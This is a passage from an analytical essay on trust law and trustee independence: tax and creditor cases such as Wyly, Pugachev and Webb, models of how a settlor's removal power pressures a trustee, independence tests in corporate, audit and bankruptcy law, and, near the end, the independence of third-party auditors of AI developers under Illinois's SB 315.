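*Goodwyn* left room for a third approach, because Quealy accepted that an agreement between the settlor and the trustees could create a taxable right. The trustees' thirteen years of unbroken obedience, the false letters signed on instruction, and a trustee who had helped to set up a trust and then got the family's business would be respectable evidence of an unwritten agreement. A court that found such an agreement could have taxed the Wylys without rejecting *Goodwyn*, but it would have needed proof of an understanding, which Nims found missing in *Wall*.

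### A tax question in a securities case

Another objection is that the SEC, not the IRS, brought the case. The Code reserves tax collection suits for the Treasury, and a judge calculating disgorgement needs only a reasonable approximation of the gain, with any uncertainty counting against the wrongdoer. The brothers argued that such a case was poorly suited to settling a difficult tax question.

Scheindlin answered that she was not collecting a tax and that any money paid should be credited against a later tax bill. The US government had filed a statement urging her to interpret the trust tax rules. If another court decided that the trusts were not grantor trusts, the brothers could ask her to cancel the judgment, but they could not do so merely because the IRS chose not to pursue them. Akers thought she would have decided the same way in an ordinary tax refund suit. That seems right, since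 her reasoning about section 674(c) does not depend on the securities violations.

### Legal or practical control as the test

Neither side of the dispute has strong precedent on section 674. Both *Goodwyn* decisions are memorandum opinions, which carry less weight in the Tax Court than its published ones, and a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. The IRS relied fully on the New York findings against the Wylys, but applying the same theory to a family whose bank tends to agree with it would be a much bigger step. When Akers wrote, shortly after the ruling, the IRS had not argued for decades that a settlor was a trustee in fact under section 674(c), although it had occasionally done so in other contexts, especially with offshore trusts.

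He saw that the reasoning could bring a trust into the settlor's estate under sections 2036 and 2038, although *Byrum* is an obstacle there. It could also affect beneficiaries. If a son is trustee of a trust for his domineering mother, the IRS might argue that she holds his powers and so has a general power of appointment. Akers thought that Ruling 95-58 would have protected settlors in the Wylys' position from estate tax if they had held the removal power themselves and could appoint only independent successors. The ruling protects the power to replace a trustee, but it is less clear that it protects a settlor who then gives the trustee orders.

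A test of legal control is easy to apply and lets Ruth know her tax position on the day she signs. It also lets a settlor like Goodwyn keep full control in practice. A test of practical control would cover him, but applying it would require an audit of years of correspondence, and Ruth's tax position would depend on the future behavior of a bank she does not legally control.

Taxpayers could also argue practical control. If Ruth died with less than the estate tax exemption, her heirs might claim that she had run the trust all along, to get a new tax basis for its investments. Courts usually hold taxpayers to the form they chose, so the heirs would probably lose, and the test would mostly favour the government.

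Akers recommended that trustees follow a proper process for decisions and record their reasons in writing. An occasional "no" may also help to show independence, he said, but Ruth could easily stage one by asking for something she does not want. A refusal is better evidence if the bank went against something she did want, such as by paying for Nina's nursing degree over her objection, and was still trustee a year later.

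## When courts treat the trust assets as the settlor's own

In the tax cases, the IRS wanted to tax settlors as if they still owned property that legally belonged to their trusts, but a creditor wants the property itself. If Ruth guaranteed a $10 million loan to her company and could not pay, the lender could reach the $5 million she had put into trust only by persuading a court that the money had never stopped being hers, that she could still take it back, or that she had given it away to cheat her creditors.

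### Pugachev's five trusts

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank in 1992 and built it into one of Russia's largest private banks. It went into insolvent liquidation in late 2010, and he fled Russia in January 2011, just after criminal investigations into the collapse began. The bank and its liquidator claimed he owed them more than $1 billion, according to the High Court's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017). Pugachev contended that the Russian state had unlawfully seized his main businesses.

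In December 2011 a New Zealand trust took over a £12 million house in London that he had bought as a home for his partner and their children. He set up four more trusts between July and November 2013. Interest.co.nz reported that by then he had asked a London firm for advice on defending his assets from Russian creditors. Together the five trusts held about $95 million.

The trustees were New Zealand companies, and some of Pugachev's lawyers and advisers were their directors, according to Bennett (2020), in *The Illusory Trust Doctrine*. Pugachev was one of the discretionary beneficiaries, people whom the trustees may choose to pay but need not. He was also the protector. In that role he could:

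- remove any trustee "with or without cause" and appoint another;
- add beneficiaries;
- veto payments, investments, the removal of beneficiaries and changes to the deed.

He could not order a payment to himself, because only the trustees could decide to make one.

The bank and its liquidator made three claims: that the "true effect" of the deeds was to leave Pugachev the owner, that the trusts were shams, and that he had transferred the assets to put them beyond his creditors' reach. Section 423 of England's Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court undo transfers made for that purpose. Mr Justice Birss accepted all three claims, as Mondaq's *An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts* notes. He spent little time on the claim under section 423, according to HSF Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017), because the other two claims had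 already decided the case.

### Powers he could use selfishly

The first holding depended on whether Pugachev's powers were fiduciary or personal. A court can intervene if a protector misuses a fiduciary power, but the holder of a personal power may use it for his own benefit. A fiduciary veto would not let Pugachev block a payment to his daughter just to keep the money for himself, whereas a personal veto would let him block every payment except those to himself.

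Birss interpreted the deeds in their context, leaving aside Pugachev's private intentions. He concluded that they did not require the protector to act for the beneficiaries as a group, although at first sight they seemed to. He relied on the extent of the powers and on the fact that their holder was also the settlor and a beneficiary, since a beneficiary would ordinarily expect to act in his own interests. He said the result might have been different if an outsider who could not benefit had held the same powers. As Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* points out, identical clauses can therefore give one protector personal powers and another fiduciary powers.

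The veto alone would only have let Pugachev stop payments to other people. The trustees could still have refused to pay him, and the house would have stayed in the trust. The removal power let him dismiss trustees who refused and appoint others who would do what he wanted. Birss concluded that Pugachev had never given up beneficial ownership, the right to enjoy the property as his own.

Judge Nims had refused to assume that a new bank would obey Helen Wall, but Wall was not a beneficiary and could appoint only independent trust companies. A trustee who paid everything to Pugachev would have been paying a permitted recipient under the deed. Bennett adds that the trustee would have had to consider the other beneficiaries but could properly take the settlor's wishes into account.

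Even so, Birss's conclusion, which he presented as a reading of the deeds, depends on a prediction that Pugachev could find a new trustee willing to pay him just because he asked. A trustee who did that without considering Pugachev's children would have acted improperly.

The deeds also provided that Pugachev would automatically stop being protector if he was "under a disability", which included facing creditors' claims, and that his adult son Victor would take over. According to Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment*, the court saw this as an attempt to make the trusts judgment-proof and would not accept it.

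### The sham holding

Birss held in the alternative that if the deeds did limit Pugachev's powers, the trusts were shams. A sham is an arrangement whose documents create rights and duties that the parties never mean to honour. Bedell Cristin's *Sham trusts* quotes his finding that Pugachev intended to keep control of the assets and to use the trusts "as a pretence to mislead third parties".

For this holding, the trustee had to share the settlor's intention. The trustee companies acted through William Patterson, the New Zealand solicitor who had drafted the first deed. According to IFC Review's *Trusts, control freakery and the dangerous game of shams*, Birss held that Patterson shared the intention because he had been reckless in failing to detect it. Birss therefore did not need to find that Patterson had plotted with Pugachev. Trust professionals had generally thought that a sham claim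 was almost hopeless when an independent professional had been trustee from the start.

The evidence for a sham is quite different from that for the first holding. Birss examined whether Pugachev's staff had run trust and non-trust assets interchangeably, whether anything changed once property entered the trusts, and whether Patterson did more than complete formalities. A lawyer can avoid the first holding by writing a deed with narrower powers, but better drafting does not help if nobody intends to follow the deed.

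A sham finding also goes further than Judge Scheindlin did with the Wylys' trusts, which lost only a tax exception.

### Powers that amount to ownership

A creditor can sometimes reach trust property without challenging the trust. In the Privy Council's *Tasarruf Mevduati Sigorta Fonu v Merrill Lynch Bank and Trust Company (Cayman)* (2011), the creditor was a Turkish public body pursuing money lost in a bank fraud. Its debtor, Mr Demirel, had created two trusts in the Cayman Islands for himself, his wife and his children, and kept a power to revoke them.

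Demirel owed no duty to anyone in deciding whether to revoke the trusts, so he was free to take the property back for himself. The court considered this power tantamount to ownership and held that he should assign it to receivers, who could use it for the creditor. Nobody had to show that the trusts were invalid. XXIV Old Buildings' *Tasarruf Mevduati Sigorta Fonu v Merrill Lynch Bank & Trust Company (Cayman)* (2011) observed that the decision was likely to alarm settlors who had kept such a power on advice that creditors could not reach the money.

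The same method would do little to help Ruth's lender. A receiver who took over Ruth's removal power could replace the bank, but no new trustee could properly pay Ruth or her creditors, because she is not a beneficiary.

In *Webb v Webb* the claimant was a wife whose marriage had ended. Her husband, Paul Webb, a New Zealand businessman, had created a trust in the Cook Islands in 2005 and named himself sole trustee. He and his son were the beneficiaries. He also appointed himself "consultant", with absolute discretion to remove and replace the trustee. Most importantly, as settlor he could replace the beneficiaries with himself alone.

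The Cook Islands Court of Appeal asked what would have happened if Webb had tried to recover the property. The trust was valid if a necessary step required the agreement of "a truly independent person", or if Webb would have owed an enforceable duty in taking that step. Webb needed nobody's agreement. His power to dismiss trustees counted against him because he could use it selfishly, but according to Bennett the court did not treat that power as enough on its own to invalidate the trust.

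In *Webb v Webb* (2020), the Privy Council upheld the decision on narrower reasoning. Lord Kitchin held that Webb still owed duties when he acted as trustee, even though the deed allowed him to act despite a conflict of interest. But Webb owed none when he used the settlor's power to make himself sole beneficiary, and this made his rights "indistinguishable from ownership". The courts also found that Webb had intended to create real trusts, so they were not shams, but he had kept too much power over the assets.

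The Court of Appeal's test does not define "truly independent" or settle whether someone can be independent if the settlor can dismiss them. Pugachev needed a trustee's agreement to recover his property, so his trusts could have passed the test if his trustees counted as independent. Birss's decision seems to assume that a trustee whom the settlor can replace at will does not count, in which case the trusts would fail. Under Ruling 95-58, by contrast, a trustee can count as independent for tax purposes even if the settlor can dismiss them every year.

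An American bankruptcy case depended more directly on the power to replace trustees. In January 1991 Stephen Lawrence put about $7 million into an offshore trust. After he went bankrupt, a court applied Florida law, although the trust documents specified the law of Mauritius, and ruled that the trust was part of his bankruptcy estate. In 1999 it ordered him to hand over the assets.

Lawrence replied that he could not. The trust's terms had removed him as a beneficiary when he filed for bankruptcy. But he could still appoint trustees, and according to Casebriefs' *In re Lawrence* the new trustees could have reinstated him and paid him everything. The bankruptcy court ordered him jailed until he complied, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2002) upheld the order.

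A removal power does not always lead to that result. In a later American case, Arline Grant could remove the trustees of an offshore trust. Lawyers advised that using the power would not be valid in the circumstances, and a district court concluded that civil contempt served no purpose if she could not comply. The two decisions seem consistent if what matters is whether the holder can lawfully use the power to get the property. Contempt also works only if the court can reach the person. An English court sentenced Pugachev to two years in prison for contempt, but he had not served the sentence because he was abroad, according to Mondaq's *Illusory trusts in the British Virgin Islands*.

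### The objection that ordinary trusts are at risk

Many trust lawyers disliked Birss's first holding because the powers looked ordinary. McDermott's *Balance of Power* calls them "fairly typical protector powers". Bennett quotes two other practitioners who found it hard to see anything unusual in the deeds. If these lawyers are right, a parent who is protector and also one of several beneficiaries may own trust assets that everyone believes are separate from hers.

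Anthony Grant, a New Zealand trusts lawyer, pointed out that a doctrine capable of invalidating so many trusts ought to appear prominently in the textbooks, and it doesn't. New Zealand case law was also awkward for the doctrine. In *Kain v Hutton* (2008), a Mrs Couper could appoint and remove the trustees and beneficiaries of a new family trust that also had independent trustees. The Supreme Court reasoned that her control let her get the shares back if she wished, and treated this as a reason to uphold the arrangement.

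Bennett replies that Birss applied an old rule to a fairly new kind of trust. A settlor has to give the property away, and one who keeps an owner's powers under the deed has not done so. Judges had little reason to discuss this rule before settlors began keeping such extensive powers, so its absence from the textbooks is weak evidence against it. Bennett accepts that the judges explained their test poorly and that settlors cannot easily tell how much control is too much.

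*Webb* gives this reply only limited support, because Webb's lawyers did not dispute that a trust fails if the settlor keeps beneficial ownership, so the Privy Council never had to defend that principle. The Privy Council also did not mention *Pugachev*. The article *More about illusory trusts* argues that the Privy Council went beyond the New Zealand decision it claimed to follow, *Clayton v Clayton* (2016). In *Clayton*, the Supreme Court treated a husband's combined powers as property to be divided on divorce, without deciding whether his trust was valid.

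The critics are right that each clause in Pugachev's deeds was unremarkable, but their argument is weaker for the clauses combined. Few independent advisers would expect a court to ignore the combined powers of a settlor who can benefit, veto payments to everyone else and dismiss any trustee who resists. A drafter can reduce the risk by stating that the protector must use each power for the beneficiaries as a group. That would address most of Birss's first holding, although a court might still find that nobody seriously meant the restriction.

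Professional trustees have a separate concern because Patterson's recklessness was enough to establish a sham. But a poor understanding of the job does not by itself make a trustee reckless. Webb's new partner became trustee of his second trust, and the judge found no sham even though she thought the partner was possibly naïve about her duties.

### Statutes that protect reserved powers

Some offshore centres have laws letting settlors keep powers of this kind. Section 86 of the British Virgin Islands Trustee Act lets a trust instrument give the settlor or someone else powers such as appointing and removing trustees, adding or excluding beneficiaries, and consenting to the trustees' decisions. Jersey and the Cayman Islands have similar provisions. Under Jersey's law, keeping a listed power does not affect the trust's validity.

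A settlor can use these laws to answer the argument that a power to replace trustees is in itself inconsistent with a trust. They are less useful against an argument based on everything the settlor has kept, taken together. *Untangling the Webb* (2020), by the law firm Collas Crill, attributes the result in *Webb* to the cumulative effect of Webb's powers. A settlor might reply that a statute listing many permitted powers also permits their combination. That reply is stronger for a settlor who cannot benefit from the trust than for one who could take all its assets.

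A statute about validity also does not settle whether creditors can use a power that the settlor has kept. The Cayman trusts in the Demirel case remained valid, but Demirel still had to give up his power to revoke them. Such a statute does not make a sham trust genuine either, and a foreign court might not apply it at all. A Florida court, for example, disregarded Lawrence's choice of Mauritian law.

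### Tax status, enforceable rights and ownership

A removal power that is harmless in one court can therefore be damaging in another, because the courts are deciding different questions. The table's last column assumes that Ruth can replace the bank only with another independent trustee and cannot benefit from the trust.

| Setting | Question | Result if the answer is yes | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
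| Income tax, section 674(c) | Does the trust fail the conditions on who controls payments? | She pays tax on the income | No, if the trustees decide alone |
| Estate tax, sections 2036 and 2038 | Did she keep an enforceable power over who benefits? | The trust counts in her estate | No, under Ruling 95-58 |
| True effect (*Pugachev*, *Webb*) | Do her powers, taken together, leave her the owner? | The property is still hers, so creditors can take it | Very unlikely |
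| Sham | Did she and the trustee intend a pretence? | The same | Depends on the evidence |
| Creditors' use of a power (*TMSF*) | Can she use a power to take the property? | A court can make her hand over the power | No |

The estate tax test and the true-effect test both start from legal powers, but the estate tax can apply even if Ruth can never benefit herself. The true-effect test depends on whether she can get the property back. If she were the sole trustee, with full discretion over payments to Nina and Nina's children, the trust would count in her estate, but it could still be a genuine trust that her creditors could not reach.

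Adding Ruth as a discretionary beneficiary would have a much larger effect on creditors' rights. In states that have adopted section 505 of the Uniform Trust Code, her creditors could reach the maximum amount the bank was allowed to pay her. They would not have to prove that she controlled the bank, and replacing it with a stricter trustee would not protect the money.

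## Stricter tests of independence and what they cost

The tax rules let Ruth appoint her oldest friend, give the bank her company's business, and replace one bank after another. A drafter can prohibit each of these in the trust instrument. Stricter terms that only narrow the choice of successors do not endanger Ruth's protection under Ruling 95-58, because no one still eligible would be related or subordinate to her under section 672(c). Their main drawback is that the family may struggle to get rid of a bad trustee.

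The calculations below reuse the invented figures from the compliance and replacement models. Refusing Ruth costs the bank $400,000 on average, because it then has an even chance (*r* = 0.5) of losing $800,000 in fees. A proven breach costs it $3 million if it involves the house and $100,000 if it involves the nursing degree.

### Narrowing the choice of successor

A drafter can start by lengthening the list of people Ruth may not appoint. In letter ruling 200531004, the IRS described a family trust that required at least one independent trustee at all times. Its definition of independent excluded the settlor's descendants, their spouses, and anyone related or subordinate to any of them. Under that wording, Ruth could not appoint Nina's husband, who is not on the section 672(c) list, or his brother, but she could still appoint her friend.

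Payments are easier to define in a legal document than friendship. A clause could exclude anyone who has received money from Ruth or her companies in the past three years, apart from trustee's fees. That would rule out Orr and keep Ruth from using side business to influence a trustee. In the earlier example, $30,000 a year of business from Ruth's company was enough to make the bank buy the house. Without that business, refusing would cost the bank $400,000 and complying would cost it $600,000, so it would refuse. The clause has to apply for as long as the bank serves, or Ruth could move the accounts there a month after the appointment.

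Limiting successors to regulated trust companies would exclude the friend, who would obey Ruth out of loyalty, but it would do less about the pressure on the bank. Suppose a regulator's penalty added $1 million to what the bank risks by wrongly refusing to pay for the nursing degree. If the chance of proving the refusal wrongful were 20%, obeying Ruth would cost the bank $220,000 on average. Defying her would cost $400,000, so the bank might still obey her to keep its fees.

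### Limiting when the settlor can remove

If Ruth could remove the bank only for cause, she could no longer threaten it over an ordinary disagreement. If that reduced the chance of removal, *r*, from 0.5 to 0.05, refusing to buy the house would cost the bank $40,000 on average. Buying it would cost $300,000 even if the chance of proof were only 10%, so the bank would refuse. But it would still obey Ruth and not pay for the degree, because obeying would cost it only $20,000. It would pay for the degree only if the chance of removal fell below 2.5%. The clause also has to define "cause" and let someone other than Ruth decide whether it exists.

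A notice requirement is milder. In one of the trusts in the same letter ruling, the settlor's child could remove a trustee without cause and without notice. A trust might instead require sixty days' written notice, with reasons, to every adult beneficiary and to someone who represents the children. If that raised the chance of proving a breach from 10% to 15%, buying the house would cost the bank $450,000 on average, and it would refuse. The children's representative matters because Nina is unlikely to object to a purchase that benefits her.

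A cap on removals limits Ruth's search for a compliant bank. If one bank in ten would comply, ten replacements give her a 65% chance of finding one, and two replacements give her 19%. If interviews double her chance on each try, the figures are 89% and 36%. Once she has used her last removal, she cannot remove the bank in office, however badly it performs.

With a single fixed term, the bank leaves on the same date whether or not it obeys Ruth. If Ruth can renew the term, the bank faces the same threat later. Near the end of a first five-year term, it could hope for eleven more years of fees, worth $550,000. If refusing Ruth meant a 60% chance of losing the renewal, refusing would cost the bank $330,000 on average, so it would buy the house.

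### Giving the choice to someone else

Ruth could also give the removal power to a protector whom she cannot replace. She could then no longer influence him by threatening to replace him, but she could still influence him through his income. If Orr expected $150,000 of legal work a year from Ruth's company for eight more years, even a 1% chance of losing it would cost him $12,000 on average. A protector who earns nothing from Ruth would not have this financial reason to obey her.

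Somebody then has to choose the next protector. In the trust that allowed removal without notice, the settlor's wife was the protector, and a trustee of another family trust could name her successor if nobody else had done so. If the bank chose the protector, Ruth would lose her influence, but the bank would be choosing its own supervisor.

A committee with members from both sides of the family could vet Ruth's nominees. Suppose one in five of the banks she picks after interviews would comply, and the committee rejects three-quarters of those and approves all the others. About 6% of the banks that take office would then be compliant, and her chance of getting at least one compliant bank in five replacements would fall from 67% to 26%. If a court made the appointment, Ruth could not interview the candidates, and she would have to go back to the judge to try again. If one bank in ten were compliant,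 her chance of getting one would be 10% per appointment. Going to court is slow, so it works better as a fallback. In the trust just described, any beneficiary could ask a court to name a trustee if nobody had done so within thirty days.

### How other fields define independence

Company directors, auditors and bankruptcy advisers also check people who may have helped to choose them. The table compares section 672(c) with four other American tests and with Delaware's 2025 law, which borrows the stock exchanges' rules.

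| Test | Family | Employment | Payments | Look-back | Who certifies | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 672(c) | Spouse at home, parents, siblings, descendants | Settlor's employees and those of companies she controls | Not covered | None | Nobody in advance; the IRS may check later | The settlor, if the instrument allows |
| Investment funds: "interested person" | Parents, children, siblings, spouses of parents and children, step-relatives | The fund's or its adviser's staff, and recent lawyers | Recent brokerage and loans | Six months for brokerage and loans, about two years for lawyers | The fund, but the SEC can overrule it | Fund shareholders |
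| New York Stock Exchange: independent director | As above, plus siblings-in-law and anyone sharing the home | Staff in the past three years | Over $120,000 to the director, or over $1 million or 2% of revenue to the director's employer | Three years | The company's own board | Shareholders |
| SEC: auditors | Spouse or equivalent, parents, children, siblings | Work for the client; one-year gap before some moves | No contingent fees, and many other services barred | The audited period and the engagement | Audit firm and audit committee; the SEC can reject | The client's audit committee |
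| Bankruptcy: "disinterested person" | Relatives who count as insiders | Directors, officers and staff | Nobody the debtor owes money | Two years before filing | The court | The client, under court supervision |
| Delaware section 144 | Exchange rules | Exchange rules | Exchange rules | Exchange rules | The company's own board | Shareholders, including a controlling one |

Orr passes section 672(c), but he would fail the fund test in the Investment Company Act, which Congress passed for companies that invest the public's savings. Under the Act, anyone who has acted as the fund's legal counsel since the start of its last two completed fiscal years is an interested person, and so are that lawyer's partners and employees. The same rule covers the investment adviser's lawyers. The Act's family list leaves out grandchildren, whom section 672(c) includes. Ruth's niece would probably fail only the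 bankruptcy test, and Ruth's friend is not on any of the lists.

The effect of a limit on payments depends heavily on how the limit is calculated. Suppose Orr works at a law firm with revenue of $4 million, of which $900,000 comes from Ruth's company. Under the NYSE (2026) rules, payments to a director's employer rule out independence only if they exceed $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. Orr passes this test, although Ruth's company provides more than a fifth of the firm's income. Orr would fail Nasdaq's test, which uses the greater of $200,000 or 5% of revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Independence Day*. A "whichever is greater" test is loosest for small firms, which are also the most likely to depend on one client.

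All these tests except section 672(c) can also disqualify people who are not on a fixed list, which could include Ruth's friend. A board applying the NYSE rules must find that a director has no material relationship with the company, because the exchange accepts that no list could anticipate every conflict. Under the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge impartially. The bankruptcy definition in the U.S. Code covers a materially adverse interest that arises "for any other reason".

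### Who applies the test

How strict a general test is depends on who applies it, and under the NYSE rules that is the board on which the director will sit. The exchange also exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors if one shareholder or group holds more than half the votes, although its audit committee must still be independent. Influence like Ruth's is greatest in these companies, because one holder can replace the whole board. The exchange is concerned with independence from management, and it does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying in itself.

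A bankruptcy trustee, who manages the property for the creditors, needs the court's approval to hire lawyers, accountants and other professionals. Under the U.S. Code, the court may deny payment to most of them if at any time during the job they were not disinterested.

A family could copy that penalty by making a trustee repay its fees if it had let Ruth direct it. Suppose the bank had already earned $400,000. Wrongly refusing to pay for the degree would then put $500,000 at risk instead of $100,000. With a 20% chance of proof, obeying Ruth would cost the bank $100,000 on average. Refusing her would cost it $40,000 under a clause allowing removal only for cause, so the two clauses together would lead the bank to pay for the degree, which neither achieves alone.

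The SEC uses a different safeguard for auditors. A lead audit partner may serve the same client for no more than five years in a row and must then spend five years away. The firm can keep the client, so it still stands to lose future fees if the client leaves. The SEC also forbids fees that depend on the auditor's findings, but a client that can drop an auditor after an unwelcome opinion can create a weaker version of the same incentive.

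### Delaware's presumption for the other side

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where judges used to decide case by case whether a director was independent enough to approve a deal that benefited an insider. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes how that changed. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a listed company's director who is not a party to the deal is presumed disinterested if the board has found that they meet the exchange's independence criteria. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption.

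In Delaware, a director who meets the criteria on the list is strongly presumed to be independent. Section 672(c) does almost the reverse, since its presumption only ever counts against a trustee. If a rule like Delaware's covered Ruth's trust, a court would presume Orr independent until Nina proved otherwise.

The Delaware General Assembly also provided that nomination by an interested person is not in itself evidence against a director. This is sensible, since someone has to nominate every director, and a controlled company could hardly have independent directors if nomination alone disqualified them. But Ruth would exercise her influence by choosing the overseer, and a court can now give that choice weight only alongside other facts. The Act also narrows who counts as a controlling shareholder. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board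 now needs at least a third of the votes plus managerial power to qualify. In 2024, before the Act, a Delaware judge found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla's decision on his pay with about a fifth of its votes.

Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) quotes a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders. The Council objected that boards generally judge independence from questionnaires that directors fill in voluntarily, so boards can miss undisclosed conflicts. The same Act lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect those questionnaires, but they will not show conflicts that a director left out.

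The first decision to apply the presumption suggests it is hard to overcome. In *Ayers v. Foley*, a shareholder of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, challenged a share award to its founder and chairman. The shareholder pointed to directors who had served on the chairman's other boards, collected fees from them for a decade, or invested with him in sports teams. According to *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (Horvath, Siegel and Wang, 2026), the judge dismissed the claim about the award in June 2026. The complaint did not explain why the fees mattered to those directors personally, or how the investments made them dependent on the chairman.

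Horvath and colleagues, who work for a corporate law firm, welcome the result as relief from weak challenges. Their point is fair about the sports teams. Fees are a harder case, because an outsider seldom knows enough about a director's finances to say how much ten years of fees mattered to them. Nina would have the same difficulty with Orr's finances.

### What happens when the checked choose the checker

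Research on company boards suggests that the usual tests of independence miss social ties that affect how boards act. In their 2009 paper *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim checked the boards of large American companies for the usual financial and family ties, then for social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or military service. By the usual test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were once social ties also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

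*Co-opted Boards*, a 2014 paper by Coles, Daniel and Naveen, measured the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. Chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance when that share was higher. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive predicted the board's monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors.

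Neither study assigned directors at random. A chief executive who stays long enough to see most of the board change may be good at the job, and that could explain part of the second result.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids this problem. Industrial plants there chose and paid the private firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that these auditors found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to recheck some readings. In the second year it also paid them for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut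 their emissions.

The reform both removed the plant's power to dismiss its auditor and raised the chance of detection, so the 80% does not measure the effect of either change alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a trustee's judgment about a nursing degree. The experiment is still good evidence that professional qualifications did not protect auditors from pressure by the clients who chose them.

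### What the stricter terms cost

Most of the safeguards make a bad trustee harder to remove. Suppose the bank's poor investments cost the trust 0.5% a year, and no court would call that a persistent failure. On $5 million, the loss is $25,000 a year, or $250,000 over ten years, which is probably more than the nursing degree would cost. A family that trusts Ruth and doubts the bank could reasonably prefer removal at will.

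Separating complaints about service from disputes over payments could reduce this drawback. An outside protector with no income from Ruth could keep the power to remove the bank at will. If Ruth keeps that power herself, the clause could suspend it for a year after the bank refuses one of her requests. Dismissing the bank during that year would need a court's approval, and complaints about fees or slow replies would usually have to wait. Ruth could still dismiss the bank in retaliation once the year ends, so the clause only weakens the threat.

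The safeguards also cost money. A friend might serve as trustee for free, but a bank will charge. Committee members may want payment, and a court application needs lawyers. Small trusts may not be able to afford any of this. The SEC exempts small audit firms from partner rotation if the audit regulator reviews the affected audits at least once every three years. Similarly, a small trust could keep a friend as trustee and pay an outside accountant to review the decisions every few years.

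Wide exclusions shrink the pool of candidates too, and they often remove the people who know most. If the trust holds shares in Ruth's company, the banks best able to value them may already lend to the company. Lawmakers have narrowed some lists of exclusions for similar reasons. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *A Weird New World* explains that in 2005 Congress removed an automatic bar on certain investment bankers from the bankruptcy definition, so they now face the general test. The SEC's *Amendments to Rule 2-01, Qualifications of Accountants* (2019) proposed concentrating on relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity.

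The remaining drawback is delay, since a trustee given sixty days' notice still holds the property during that time. The delay hardly matters when the complaint is about fees, but it could be disastrous if the trustee is stealing, so a notice clause needs an exception that lets a court or protector suspend the trustee immediately.

### A fixed list or a test of facts

The argument for a fixed list like section 672(c) is that it gives families certainty, which the bankruptcy test lacks. The law comment *Jay Alix, Mckinsey, and a Lack of Clarity* blames that test's vague definition of "disinterested" for numerous lawsuits. Horvath and colleagues likewise trace Delaware's change to companies' complaints about unpredictable rulings.

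With a fixed list, settlors also know whom to choose instead. A test based on facts can disqualify a compliant friend and allow a relative who is independent in practice. Appearances also matter. When the SEC adopted its auditor changes in 2020, it cited the Supreme Court's view that the public must perceive financial statements as accurate, not just receive accurate ones. Even if Ruth's friend had good reasons for turning Nina down, Nina would have trouble believing it.

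The fund rules combine a fixed list with case-by-case decisions. The U.S. Code sets out the list, and the SEC can add a particular person by order because of a material business or professional relationship. The order takes effect after at least sixty days and does not change that person's status for any earlier period. If the IRS had the same power, it could declare that Orr was no longer independent of Ruth, and she would have to find someone else, but the IRS could not use the order to reopen ten years of tax returns.

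## Independence of the people and bodies that oversee AI

An AI developer that hires an outside firm to check its safety work usually chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. It also controls the models, logs and internal documents that the firm needs to see.

The questions about trustees therefore also apply to an AI overseer, meaning a person, institution or AI system that checks a developer or an AI system on someone else's behalf. The questions are who selects and pays the overseer, who controls access to the evidence, who can dismiss the overseer, and who can replace the people holding that power. In 2026 lawmakers answered some of these questions for developers, who answered others themselves.

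### Illinois: an annual audit that the developer buys

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which includes an audit requirement, on July 6, 2026. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement in its AI law, the RAISE Act, but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. From 2028, these companies must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

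Under the Act's independence clause, a developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the other party clearly counts, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer is harder to classify, because the Act expressly allows the fee. On the natural reading, owning a few of the developer's shares would disqualify an auditor, but needing the developer's fees to stay in business would not, so Orr would pass.

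The developer selects the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The developer never needs to dismiss an auditor, since it can hire a different firm the next year. Over several years it could look for a lenient firm, much as Ruth could look for a compliant bank.

However, the developer must publish a copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it, with a list of the people who worked on the audit. A developer that changes firms after a bad report therefore does so in public, whereas Ruth can dismiss a bank without anyone outside the family noticing.

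The Act is strongest on access. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The Act is weaker on publication, because the developer redacts the report, for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and the state receives the redacted version. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, since the Act exempts any that the state holds from public records requests, but it gives officials no clear right to them.

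The auditor also checks the developer mainly against the developer's own framework, so even a fully independent auditor would have to pass a company that followed a weak one.

### California: standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one

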